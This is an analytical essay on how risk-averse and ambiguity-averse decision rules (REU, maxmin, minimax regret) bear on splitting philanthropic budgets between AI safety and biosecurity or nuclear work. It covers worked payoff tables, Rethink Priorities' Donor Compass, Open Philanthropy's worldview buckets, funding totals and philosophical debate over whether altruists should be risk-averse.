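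The companion report shows the same pattern. Even slight difference-making risk aversion makes the riskier project in the first table worse than doing nothing, along with every other project that has a 45% chance of being harmful if it has any effect. The safer project remains worthwhile under slight to moderate risk aversion of this kind.

When a funder values lower risk in itself, the conservative project no longer scores negatively, but the risky one sometimes still does. In most estimates, the conservative project lowers risk, so giving the worst estimates extra weight barely changes its score. The risky project raises risk in many estimates, and under the stronger ambiguity aversion these outweigh the rest. A funder who accepts the usual objections to difference-making risk aversion can therefore ignore the conservative project's negative scores, but still has to decide how much ambiguity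 to tolerate before funding the risky one.

### Which projects could backfire

Duffy's model doesn't compare AI work with other catastrophic-risk work. Its implications for that choice depend on which projects in each field resemble the model's risky project. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk based partly on Duffy's results, Clatterbuck (2024) suggested how to sort them but warned that the examples were speculative.

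| Field | Looks good under caution | In between | Looks bad under caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Protective equipment, air filtration | Technology for rapid mRNA vaccines | Hunting for dangerous viruses or engineering them |
| AI | Governance, evaluations | A pause in development | Designing new agentic capabilities |

Air filters have predictable effects, could hardly make an extinction-level pandemic more likely, and are useful even if no such pandemic threatens. Vaccine technology saves many lives but might also make viruses easier to engineer. Looking for the next pandemic virus could let scientists prepare a vaccine in advance, or it could give the virus to people who would misuse it. A pause in AI development could let less scrupulous developers get ahead.

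A cautious funder who follows this sorting should choose between projects before choosing between fields, since it groups air filters with AI evaluations but not with virus hunting. But AI governance may not belong in the safe group. Clatterbuck also argues that effects are easier to predict when an action, such as giving a hospital protective equipment, changes one part of a well-understood system than when they depend on how people react to one another. Because of such reactions, a measure meant to prevent nuclear war might make war more likely, and so might a rule that leads AI companies or governments to race. Tests of a model's abilities before release are less exposed to this problem than treaties or campaigns.

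Biosecurity therefore seems to offer more projects that satisfy every kind of caution, so a difference-making or ambiguity-averse funder has some reason to favour it. A funder who wants to avoid the worst states of the world may favour AI work instead. Clatterbuck points out that the worst outcome may be a long and miserable future, for instance under an AI dictatorship, rather than extinction. If AI work makes that future less likely and has little chance of bringing about such a dictatorship, REU gives the work extra weight.

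Working on these models also led Clatterbuck to find difference-making risk aversion less plausible and ambiguity aversion more plausible, because many of the large expected values depended on whether a tiny probability was one in a million or one in a billion. Someone with those attitudes would fund the conservative project among Duffy's, as well as research that narrows down the probabilities.

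### What Duffy's model leaves out

Duffy applies weighted linear utility to the good a project adds, which amounts to setting the value of the rest of the world to zero, because estimating the real value seemed intractable. Yet the REU calculation includes a baseline, built from eight states that combine whether hens are suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the future. Duffy could have applied weighted linear utility to those states too. The eight states also cover very little of what makes a world good or bad. They leave out a lasting dictatorship and the wide uncertainty about distant civilisations that can make cautious rules agree with expected value.

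Duffy acknowledges that many of the inputs are guesses. The model covers small amounts of money spent at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns and diversification, so it can be used to rank projects but not to divide a large budget between them. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, an outside review of the series that includes Duffy's report, found that the series was inconclusive and that it would take more research to show that existential risk shouldn't be the top priority.

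Rethink Priorities has since built tools that do divide budgets. Its 2024 Portfolio Builder adds simplified cost curves to the same decision rules. Its *Moral Parliament Tool* treats attitudes to risk as parts of worldviews, and imaginary delegates for those worldviews decide together how to spend the money.

### The Donor Compass

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Donor Compass, which turns a donor's moral views, beliefs and attitude to risk into a recommended portfolio. Rethink Priorities' pooled *Cross-Cause Fund* uses the same model and distributed more than $700,000 in its first round. Unlike Duffy's report, this model separately scores real funds for AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear policy.

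Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* scores them for a donor who cares only about humans and gives some weight to the far future. One version of this donor is risk-neutral, and the other is "upside-skeptical". The upside-skeptical donor distrusts the most optimistic simulations, so they give less and less weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile and none to those above the 99.9th. The figures are in units of 10³⁰ because they include all the generations that might live if humanity survives.

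| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 11.2 | −0.5 |
| Nuclear policy | 11.1 | −0.5 |
| AI safety | 1.1 | −27.1 |

The risk-neutral donor with $10 million gives it all to biosecurity. With $100 million, the same donor gives 60% to biosecurity and 40% to nuclear policy because of diminishing returns. The upside-skeptical donor gives $10 million to global health instead, whose score hardly changes between the two profiles.

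The upside-skeptical profile discounts only the top of the distribution, so it can give a favourable gamble a negative score. Suppose 2% of simulations show a gain of 100 units, 1% show a loss of 100, and the rest show nothing. The expected value is 1, but the profile discards nearly all the gains and none of the losses, so the score is about −0.95. The funds' negative scores therefore mean that their gains are concentrated in a few simulations and that the others include enough harm to outweigh the discounted gains, not that the funds are more likely to do harm than good.

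Even so, if a donor is unsure which profile is right and averages the scores, weighted by the donor's credence in each profile, the AI fund becomes worse than nothing once the skeptical profile has a credence of about 4%, while the biosecurity fund stays positive until about 96%. This is the most direct numerical evidence that caution favours other catastrophic-risk work over AI work, but it is only as reliable as the assumed chances that each fund's grants raise or lower the risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities has less confidence in how it divides money among these three funds than in the rest of its recommended portfolio, because that division depends on very uncertain estimates of the danger in each area.

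The method of combining views also affects whether the donor splits the money. Suppose the donor gives 80% credence to the skeptical profile and 20% to the risk-neutral one. If the donor uses each profile to allocate a share of the money equal to its credence, 80% goes to global health and 20% to biosecurity. If the donor averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets everything because its risk-neutral score is so large.

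Beliefs about AI affect the recommendations less than one might expect. At launch, the Cross-Cause Fund reduced the scores of all non-AI funds by 40% because AI might make their work less useful. A Rethink Priorities staff member chose that figure after informally asking several people, some at AI laboratories. Raising the reduction to 90% would send little more money to AI work and less to catastrophic risks overall, since biosecurity and nuclear work would lose value too. The staff member attributed this to how attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the methods of combining worldviews interact. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes a separate multiplier for each fund, which can exceed 1 if a donor expects AI to make that fund's work more effective.

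The tool still handles harm crudely in one respect. It lowers a fund's overall effectiveness as the fund receives more money, but it doesn't distinguish between extra grants that achieve nothing and extra grants that backfire. For a cautious donor, that distinction can determine whether a larger grant is worth making. It may matter most in AI policy, where several groups try to influence the same governments and one group's mistake can damage the others' work.

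## Which rules produce fixed buckets

A donor can rerun a tool like the Donor Compass after every new forecast, but a foundation with staff in two fields can't easily move its money every few months. It would prefer a split that stays right as forecasts change. For the running example, the next table shows the percentage of the budget that goes to AI work under each rule as the credence in Short rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

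| Rule | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, linear returns | 0 | 0 | 0 | any | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value, square-root returns | 13 | 23 | 36 | 50 | 64 | 76 | 86 | 92 | 97 |
| Logarithm of added good | 3 | 18 | 32 | 47 | 61 | 76 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| REU on added good | 0 | 0 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
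| Maxmin expected utility | 0 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Minimax expected regret | 0 | 11 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Maximin on added good | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Minimax regret | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| REU on the world, Short far worse | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| REU on the world, Long far worse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

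The risk function is r(p) = p² throughout. For maxmin expected utility and minimax expected regret, the credal set runs from 0.25 below the credence at the top of the column to 0.25 above it, cut off at 0 and 1. Returns are linear in every row except the square-root row.

Risk aversion alone doesn't produce a fixed bucket. A funder who values the logarithm of added good gives AI work a share of (78p − 6)/54, where p is the credence in Short, unless that figure falls below 0 or above 1. Between those limits, each 0.1 increase in p moves about 14% of the budget to AI work. Under minimax expected regret, the funder also splits the budget at a wide range of credences, but the share changes even faster with p. Under world risk aversion with a lopsided baseline, the funder never splits the budget.

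REU on added good gives AI work a fixed bucket of 47% (exactly 7/15) for credences from about 0.225 to about 0.632, and nothing or everything outside that range. Maxmin expected utility gives the same share as long as the credal set includes credences on both sides of 0.4. Under maximin and minimax regret, the shares are the same at every credence.

When a bucket depends on probabilities, the allocation jumps once credence moves outside the bucket's range. Under REU on added good, the foundation that raised its credence in Short from 0.6 to 0.8 after one month's forecasts would have moved 53% of its budget into AI work, compared with 20% if it had matched its AI share to its credence. To keep the 47% share from 0.2 to 0.8, it would need a risk function of about r(p) = p^4.1, or a higher power. Someone that cautious would rather save 10 people for certain than take a 30% chance of saving 1,000.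 With a milder function, r(p) = p^1.5, the bucket runs only from 0.29 to 0.54.

### The kink at equal outcomes

For a funder with a credence of 0.6 who applies REU to added good, the graph of the score against the AI share is two straight lines that meet in a peak at 7/15. The left line rises at a rate of 6.6 units per whole budget, and the right line falls at a rate of 0.6. A new forecast changes the slopes of both lines but not the point where they meet, because that point is the split at which the money does equal good in Short and Long. The peak stays there until one of the lines changes direction. The graph for the logarithm is a smooth curve whose peak moves as the credence changes.

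The lines change direction at 0.225 and 0.632, the same credences at which a funder with world risk aversion switches sides. The left-hand line uses the weights for a world where Short is far worse, and the right-hand line uses the weights for a world where Long is far worse. If the baseline is lopsided, only one of the two lines remains, so there is no peak.

Maxmin expected utility and maximin have their kink at the same split for the same reason. Under minimax regret, the kink is at 60%, where the regrets in the two states are equal.

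Economists have studied this behaviour in insurance and investment. In *First order versus second order risk aversion*, Segal and Spivak (1990) distinguished two kinds of risk aversion by how quickly the risk premium, the expected value a person would give up to avoid a gamble, shrinks as the gamble gets smaller. Under second-order risk aversion, halving a small gamble cuts the premium to about a quarter, so a small enough gamble with a favourable average is always worth taking. Under first-order risk aversion, halving the gamble only halves the premium, so even a tiny favourable gamble may not be worth taking.

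In the running example, suppose a funder with a credence of 0.6 in Short starts from the 7/15 split and considers moving another 1% of the budget to AI work. The move adds 0.09 units in Short and subtracts 0.06 in Long, for an expected gain of 0.03. With logarithmic utility, the premium is only about 0.0005, so the funder makes the move. Under REU, the premium is 0.036, which is more than the gain, so the funder keeps the 7/15 split. A smaller move wouldn't change this decision, because moving 0.1% of the budget would divide both the gain and the premium by ten.

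Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, shows that rules like REU, which weight outcomes by rank, must have kinks where payoffs are equal. Expected-utility maximisers have kinks only if their utility function has one, for example at a tax threshold or at the edge of bankruptcy. A foundation with a target could have such a function. Suppose the board wants to do at least 4 units of good and counts each unit of shortfall double. The share going to AI work is then a third at credences from 0.25 to 0.4, and jumps to two thirds from 0.4 to about 0.57. These shares are fixed too, but they come from the board's target.

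### Why a cautious investor may not trade

The best-known fixed position in economics comes from Dow and Werlang's *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*. In standard expected utility theory, there is exactly one price at which an investor neither buys an uncertain asset nor sells it short. They showed that for an investor who dislikes ambiguity, there is a range of such prices.

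*The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) illustrates this with an asset that pays either 1 or 3. The investor in effect thinks the chance of the higher payment is between 40% and 70%, so the expected payment is between 1.8 and 2.4. The investor buys at prices below 1.8 and sells short at prices above 2.4. At prices in between, the investor does nothing, because buying would lose money on average if the chance were 40%, and selling short would lose money on average if it were 70%.

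A funder at the 7/15 split faces the same kind of choice. Moving 1% of the budget to AI work gives up 0.06 units for certain in return for 0.15 units if AI arrives soon, which is like paying 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar in Short. An expected-value maximiser buys tickets when their credence in Short is above 0.4 and sells when it is below. Under maxmin expected utility, the funder buys only if every credence in the set is above 0.4 and sells only if every one is below. Dow and Werlang held beliefs constant and varied the price, whereas here the payoffs fix the price at 40 cents and the forecasts vary.

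Their investor also starts with wealth that is certain. The funder's outcome is certain only at the split that does equally well in both states, so starting from a split that favors one state removes the inertia.

REU also gives different weights on either side of the split. At a credence of 0.6, the funder gives Short a weight of 0.36 when deciding whether to buy tickets and 0.84 when deciding whether to sell them. The price of 0.4 falls between the two, so the funder does neither. Chateauneuf and Ventura describe a general condition, from earlier work by Abouda and Chateauneuf, for people who weight outcomes this way and whose utility has no increasing returns. It concerns perfect hedges, which are mixtures of two options that remove all uncertainty. If r(p) + r(1 − p) is never more than 1, these people always prefer a perfect hedge to the less attractive of its two options. The function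 r(p) = p² meets the condition. At p = 0.6, for example, the sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. But the condition doesn't guarantee that they prefer the hedge to the more attractive option, and at a credence of 0.7 the funder doesn't.

The hedge is perfect only because the example treats the result in each state as certain. Suppose that in either state the budget has an even chance of doing one unit more or one unit less than the payoff table implies. Under REU with r(p) = p², the AI share then rises in steps as the credence rises, from 0% to 33%, 47%, 60% and 100%. The 47% share lasts only from about 0.30 to 0.52, and a funder with a credence of 0.6 chooses 60%. With many possible results in each state, the steps would become small and the share would follow the credence fairly closely. Real grants have very uncertain results, so REU probably supports fixed shares much less strongly than the table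 suggests. Maxmin expected utility is less affected, because when the odds within a state are known, it uses only the average result.

### Why the share is 47%

The size of a bucket depends on the payoffs, and the bucket for AI work can shrink when that work becomes more effective. Suppose a discovery doubles what AI work achieves in Short, from 10 units to 20. The budget would then do equal good in both states with 28% going to AI work, so a funder who applies maximin to added good would cut the AI share from 47% to 28%. Under minimax regret, the AI share would rise from 60% to 76%, because neglecting AI work would now be a bigger mistake. A funder who follows REU or maxmin expected utility at a credence of 0.6 would abandon the fixed bucket and put everything into AI work, because the ticket that pays a dollar in Short would now cost 24 cents.

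Neither maximin nor minimax regret favours an even division by default. Maximin leads to one only if AI work and other work combined do as much good in Short as in Long. In the payoff table, the totals are 11 and 10, so the AI share happens to be near half. Minimax regret leads to an even division only if neglecting AI work would be as large a mistake as neglecting other work. A foundation that justifies a 50/50 split as caution is implicitly claiming that one of these conditions holds for its grants.

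The rules also don't justify a bucket for every field. With two states and linear returns, a funder who follows maximin or minimax regret never needs more than two projects. If pandemic work does more good than nuclear work in both states, all non-AI money goes to pandemic work. Separate buckets for AI, pandemics and nuclear war would require at least a third state, such as one in which AI arrives late, after a nuclear crisis.

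### Buckets as foundations use them

Some large funders divide their money between causes that they can't confidently compare. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he co-founded, put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One might favour charities that serve the global poor, another the welfare of farmed animals, and a third the reduction of catastrophic risks.

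Risk aversion played no part in this. Karnofsky wrote that the organisation aimed to be risk-neutral, because a foundation that does no good suffers nothing comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. His first argument for splitting the money was that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. At that rate, if one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, putting everything into it does 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly does 14.

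That curve bends more sharply than the square root, but the shares still vary with credence. In the running example, AI work would get 30% of the budget at a credence of 0.2, 70% at 0.6 and 86% at 0.8. Karnofsky claimed only that each plausible worldview should get substantial support, not that the shares should be fixed or equal.

Another of his arguments could justify a share that doesn't depend on forecasts. Before knowing who would become rich, people with different values might agree that whoever did would put some money into everyone's most important causes. Because returns diminish so quickly, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain a great deal. But this agreement is between people who want different things, while AI safety funders and pandemic preparedness funders often want the same thing and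 disagree about when AI will arrive.

Buckets of this kind also have their own standards of success. Karnofsky described funding grants that seemed "strong by the standards of its cause/associated worldview", as long as they also had a reasonable chance of competing with grants elsewhere. More recently, Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to the global health charity evaluator GiveWell in July 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. GiveWell chooses programmes with its own cost-effectiveness threshold, so nobody has to compare a GiveWell grant with one for AI safety to approve it. That threshold was eight times GiveWell's benchmark when Coefficient's board set aside money for 2026.

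None of the rules in the table produces fixed buckets. Each requires the funder to measure both kinds of work in the same unit and set the split by comparing them. Suppose a foundation with 47% of its budget in AI work finds an unfunded pandemic project that would do twice as much good, in both Short and Long, as its weakest AI grant. Under every rule in the table, it should move the money from that grant to the pandemic project. If each bucket has its own standard, the foundation keeps the AI grant as long as it meets the standard for AI grants.

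Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, mainly argues that worldviews may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no obvious common scale for the good they aim at. It grants that this is controversial. But it lists only four worldviews, and one of them covers all global catastrophic risks, including both AI and pandemics. The good done by work on these two risks is hard to estimate, but both kinds of work lower the chance of a catastrophe, so they share a scale. The argument for separating animal welfare from global health therefore doesn't justify separating AI from biosecurity. It would apply better if a foundation supported pandemic work partly to save lives in ordinary outbreaks and AI work only for the sake of the distant future.

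Some of the practical arguments still apply. Karnofsky wanted staff in several causes so that the organisation could expand quickly in whichever looked best ten years later. He found it hugely beneficial to have one person working full-time on a cause, with a few colleagues who knew enough to give feedback, and thought further staff usually added much less. This supports keeping at least a small programme in each field.

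Losses from moving money can also hold shares steady, even without risk aversion. Suppose that shifting the whole budget from one field to the other would waste 2 units of good, and smaller shifts would waste proportionally less. A foundation that maximises expected value would then keep its current allocation at any credence between about 0.27 and 0.53. It could keep an even split for years this way, but only if it started with one.

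### Whose budget to hedge

All the results in the table assume that the funder is the only donor. If a cautious donor cares about the good that all donors do together, the 47% share applies to their combined spending, and a small donor should fund only the neglected side. Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a grantmaking platform, lists AI safety funding for 2025 that adds up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million, Longview Philanthropy for $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for $35 million. The total is rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, part of Coefficient's figure comes from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and the list leaves out AI companies'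 spending on their own safety research.

The expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which is listed as having given nothing to AI safety in 2025. However, $1 billion of the total is Coefficient's planned spending on all catastrophic risks, including biosecurity.

Biosecurity and nuclear work get much less than AI from the funders whose giving can be broken down. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified 86% of SFF's roughly $34 million in grants as AI (about $29 million) and 7% as biosecurity (about $2.4 million). A similar amount was left for everything else, including nuclear war. Longview directed over $75 million in 2025, with $60 million going to AI and roughly $15 million to all its other causes, including nuclear weapons policy. Together, the two funders put about 82% of their money into AI.

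If all donors divided their money in the same way, $566 million for AI would mean about $124 million for everything else. With the payoffs in the running example, the combined total would do equal good in Short and Long only if other work received $647 million. A donor with a credence of 0.6 who applied REU or maximin to the combined total would therefore give every dollar to pandemic and nuclear work, unless they had more than about $520 million. The ratio is a guess based on two funders known for their interest in AI, but it would have to be badly wrong to change where a donor with $1 million would give under these rules.

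The answer could change depending on whose money the donor counts. Governments pay for vaccines, disease surveillance and arms control. If the donor counts that spending and it outweighs the money for AI safety, AI is the more neglected side, and the same donor with the same credence should give everything to AI work. Counting AI companies' safety research makes AI less neglected. A good test is whether the spending does the same job as the donor's grant would. A national flu vaccine programme may do little against an engineered pathogen, and a company's work on making its chatbot follow instructions may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

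Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's list, so its split largely determines the field's, at least for AI. If any private funder has reason to hold fixed shares on behalf of the whole field, Coefficient Giving does. Smaller donors can then fund what it leaves out.

The balance may not last. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to the technology news site TNW. Paying out a tenth of that each year would yield $37 billion, 20 times Manifund's total for 2026, though nobody knows how much would go to catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is also unsure how much will arrive or when, but it is expanding its grants now because organisations need time to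 hire and plan.

TNW notes that this money rises and falls with the value of AI companies. If their stock does best when transformative AI is close, these donors will have the most to give in Short and the least in Long. A cautious donor whose wealth doesn't depend on AI would then have an extra reason to fund work that pays off in Long. That donor would also need to check the field's totals every year, because keeping the overall split fixed can require a small donor to switch between Short and Long work whenever a large donor changes its allocation.

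## Should altruists be risk-averse at all

A funder has reason to follow a risk-averse rule only if the funder ought to be risk-averse. The objections to risk aversion about one's own contribution do not settle whether an altruist may be risk-averse about how the world turns out. Lara Buchak has argued that people who choose on behalf of others often must be risk-averse, and Pettigrew (2022) draws an alarming conclusion from a similar view in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*

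### The case for caution

The case for risk aversion starts from the claim that rational people can differ in their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets equal pleasure from every new species. She is sure to see 49 at one reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but it seems sensible to choose the first. Even a slightly risk-averse function, r(p) = p^1.03, is enough to explain that choice.

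The next claim is that someone who chooses for other people should respect their attitudes to risk, and should choose cautiously if those attitudes are unknown. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes an example Buchak uses to support it. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you don't know which. Heat cures a spasm completely but causes intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice leaves moderate pain if it's a spasm and mild pain if it's a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely, because you don't know whether your acquaintance would accept the gamble of using heat.

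Nobody knows the risk attitudes of people who haven't been born, so Buchak holds that decisions whose largest effects fall on future people should be very cautious, though within reason. As a rough guide, she suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the reasonable limit. That means r(0.5) = 1/6, or a risk function of about r(p) = p^2.6. In the running example, if Long is far worse than Short, a funder with this function keeps the whole budget in pandemic and nuclear work until its credence in Short passes about 0.70, compared with 0.4 under expected value.

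Pettigrew thinks Buchak's default is too strong. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that your acquaintance would refuse a gamble, you could surely take it for them. Pettigrew would instead combine the attitudes that the affected people have or might have, giving extra weight to the cautious ones. In the supporting example, eight roped hikers reach a dangerous stretch where one fall would injure them all. The leader has no time to consult the others but knows that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. All eight agree about the odds and about how good or bad each outcome would be. Pettigrew thinks the leader should side with the three and turn back.

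### Whether other people's attitudes should count

Snowden argues that Sheila may be cautious with her own birthday, but that someone choosing between gambles with other people's welfare should maximise those people's expected welfare.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives this view some support. Suppose that everyone's preferences between gambles fit expected utility theory, that a planner's do too, and that the planner follows the others whenever they all agree. The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs. If the planner is impartial, the weights are equal, and the planner maximises the expected sum.

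A risk-averse planner can choose a programme that everyone affected considers worse. Suppose one programme gives each of 100 villagers 4 units of welfare for certain, while another has an equal chance of giving them all 10 units or nothing. If the villagers maximise expected welfare, they all prefer the gamble, which is worth 5 units to each of them. But a planner who looks at total welfare and uses r(p) = p² to weight the probability of the better outcome values the gamble at 250 and the certain programme at 400, and so chooses the certain programme.

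But the theorem assumes that rational people maximise expected utility, which Buchak denies. If the villagers themselves had r(p) = p², they would all want the certain 4 units, and the cautious planner would be giving them what they want. The theorem is also about utility, not welfare. A villager can maximise expected utility and still be cautious about welfare, if each extra unit of welfare adds less utility than the last. Snowden's conclusion follows from the theorem only if we also assume that utility measures welfare.

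Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, ask why anyone should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If such an attitude is a personal judgment about how to pursue one's goals, it gives others little reason to follow it, unless they are acting as that person's legal proxy or elected representative. If it reflects what is really in the person's interest, a different problem arises. The next table adds numbers to their example, in which two policies affect only Ann and Bob, who both have r(p) = p².

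| Chance | First policy: Ann | First policy: Bob | Second policy: Ann | Second policy: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 98% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her 10 units. Bob also prefers it, because his chance of getting anything is tiny under either policy and the first offers him a larger prize. Yet in every row the two policies produce the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. An impartial planner therefore has no reason to prefer one to the other, and would find it hard to explain to a third person why that person should give up anything for the first policy. The planner cannot both follow Ann and Bob's unanimous preference and care only about how good the outcomes are.

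Mogensen uses a similar case against Pettigrew's method, which combines everyone's risk functions into one and applies it to total welfare. Suppose two people with r(p) = p² have 5 units each, and a coin toss would give 11 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each person values the toss at 2.75, less than the 5 they already have, so both would refuse it. Pettigrew's method favours the toss because the total rises from 10 to 11 however the coin lands. Pettigrew replies to an objection of this kind that any plausible theory concerned with total welfare would do the same. That is a good defence of the choice, but Mogensen's complaint is that we can't claim to respect two people's attitudes to risk if we use a method that overrules both of them. Someone who wants to respect those attitudes should follow the two individual valuations, and will then sometimes choose an option that is certain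 to be worse in total. Mogensen thinks this fits better with a morality based on what one can justify to each person than with one based only on good outcomes.

The hiking example doesn't settle the matter either, because the leader has a simpler reason to turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that people's intuitions follow a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who agreed to it, whatever the patient's general attitude to risk, and why it is fine to give somebody a raffle ticket instead of its price in cash. Most grants to prevent catastrophes are more like the raffle ticket than the climb, since at worst they usually fail to help. The duty would matter for grants that could backfire, such as those for engineering dangerous viruses to study them.

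None of this shows that an altruist must be neutral about risk. A donor could ignore everyone else's attitude to risk and still be cautious, because they think caution is the right way to pursue good outcomes under uncertainty. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason...*, allows only a practical exception to risk neutrality, which is that some caution now may keep a donor motivated to give later.

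### People who may never exist

Existential-risk grants affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. This is a problem for anyone who wants to respect the risk attitudes of everyone affected, because scoring a gamble from a person's point of view requires a welfare level for that person in every outcome. Mogensen argues that people have no welfare level in outcomes where they never exist, so the score is undefined. Some philosophers would count nonexistence as zero welfare, but Mogensen does not find this credible.

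A possible repair is to take each population that might exist, work out how well its members fare by their own attitudes to risk, and then apply the risk function again across the populations. Mogensen tests it on two gambles with three equally likely states. Everyone has the risk function r(p) = p², and a dash means the person never exists.

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3, gamble G | State 3, gamble H |
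|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

The gambles differ only in State 3, where H adds Csaba. Under G, each state has a different population, so the rule scores the totals of 4, 10 and 10 directly and gets 6.67. Under H, States 2 and 3 have the same population, so the rule first scores that population person by person, which gives 2.5 for Afryea, 2.5 for Beom-seok and 0.25 for Csaba. The overall score falls to 4.56, even though H adds a life worth living and harms nobody, because the rule applies caution twice to the same uncertainty.

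Mogensen knows of no method that avoids such results and still respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed. One could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respecting those attitudes would have almost no implications for the distant future.

The choice can also determine what attitudes to risk future people have. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The first would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, she should have had the other according to that child's attitude to risk, because the cautious child would reject the gamble she took and the risk-loving child would favor the gamble she declined.

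She could judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, but a second example counts against that. Parents choose between a suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, and a city centre, where the child would grow up to love risk. In both places the child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but either life would go slightly better in the suburb. Parents using this method would still choose the city, because a child who loves risk would value the gamble more than a cautious child would.

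Pettigrew tries to limit the problem by saying that if every possible population would reject a gamble, nobody should take it on their behalf. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that this condition will seldom hold, and that the same puzzles arise even if the populations are all cautious but to different degrees.

These problems do not arise for people alive today, since they certainly exist. But if the only thing at stake for each of them is whether a catastrophe kills them, their attitudes to risk make no difference, because any attitude to risk favours a higher chance of survival. A funder acting for them should therefore maximise the expected number of them who survive. Their risk aversion matters only if some outcomes are worse for them than dying.

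### Repeated gambles

Another argument is that even if caution is permissible, it makes no difference in the long run. Zhao imagines a health official choosing between a response that has an even chance of saving all 1,000 infected people or none, and one that is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the certain 400. But if officials faced 100 independent outbreaks and always took the gamble, the chance of saving fewer people overall than the certain option would is below 2%. Zhao applies this reasoning even to choices that nobody faces twice, because each one belongs to the series of gambles that a person takes over a lifetime, and to the larger set that everybody takes.

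Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves a result about two options with different expected values, each followed by the same series of independent gambles. If the series is long enough, risk-weighted expected utility (REU) favours the option with the higher expected value, as long as the risk function has no jumps and the later gambles don't grow without limit. The result also holds for most concave utility functions. It bears on a single choice if people should pick the best plan for the whole series and stick to it.

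However, "long enough" can be very long. In Wilkinson's example, $50 either cures one person of blindness for certain or has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. A donor whose utility is the square root of the number cured switches to the gamble only if the choice comes up more than 2,540 times. Under REU with r(p) = p², it takes about 320,000 repetitions. (Wilkinson gives a figure of 11, but after 11 gambles there is still a 90% chance that nobody has been cured, and the series scores about 1.1 against 11 for the safe choice.)

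However many gambles come later, a risk-averse rule will also still favor caution if the stakes of the current decision are high enough. Wilkinson points out that the most important decisions tend to be both rare and large. For example, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick decided only once whether to fund research on the contraceptive pill. If people should judge each decision as it comes instead of following a lifelong plan, the rule also still favors caution in the last few decisions of a series. A foundation that expects transformative AI within five years may already be making its last few decisions.

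A single arrival date settles every funder's bet on when AI will arrive, so these bets don't average out as independent repeated gambles would. In the running example, the funder with a credence of 0.6 and r(p) = p² prefers the 7/15 split, which always adds 5.2 units, to all AI work, which scores 4.88. If there were two such budgets with independent arrival dates, putting both into AI work would score 10.7 and splitting both would score 10.4, so a single repetition would be enough to remove the case for splitting. With one date for both budgets, all AI work would score 9.8 and splitting would still score 10.4, and splitting would stay ahead however many budgets shared that date.

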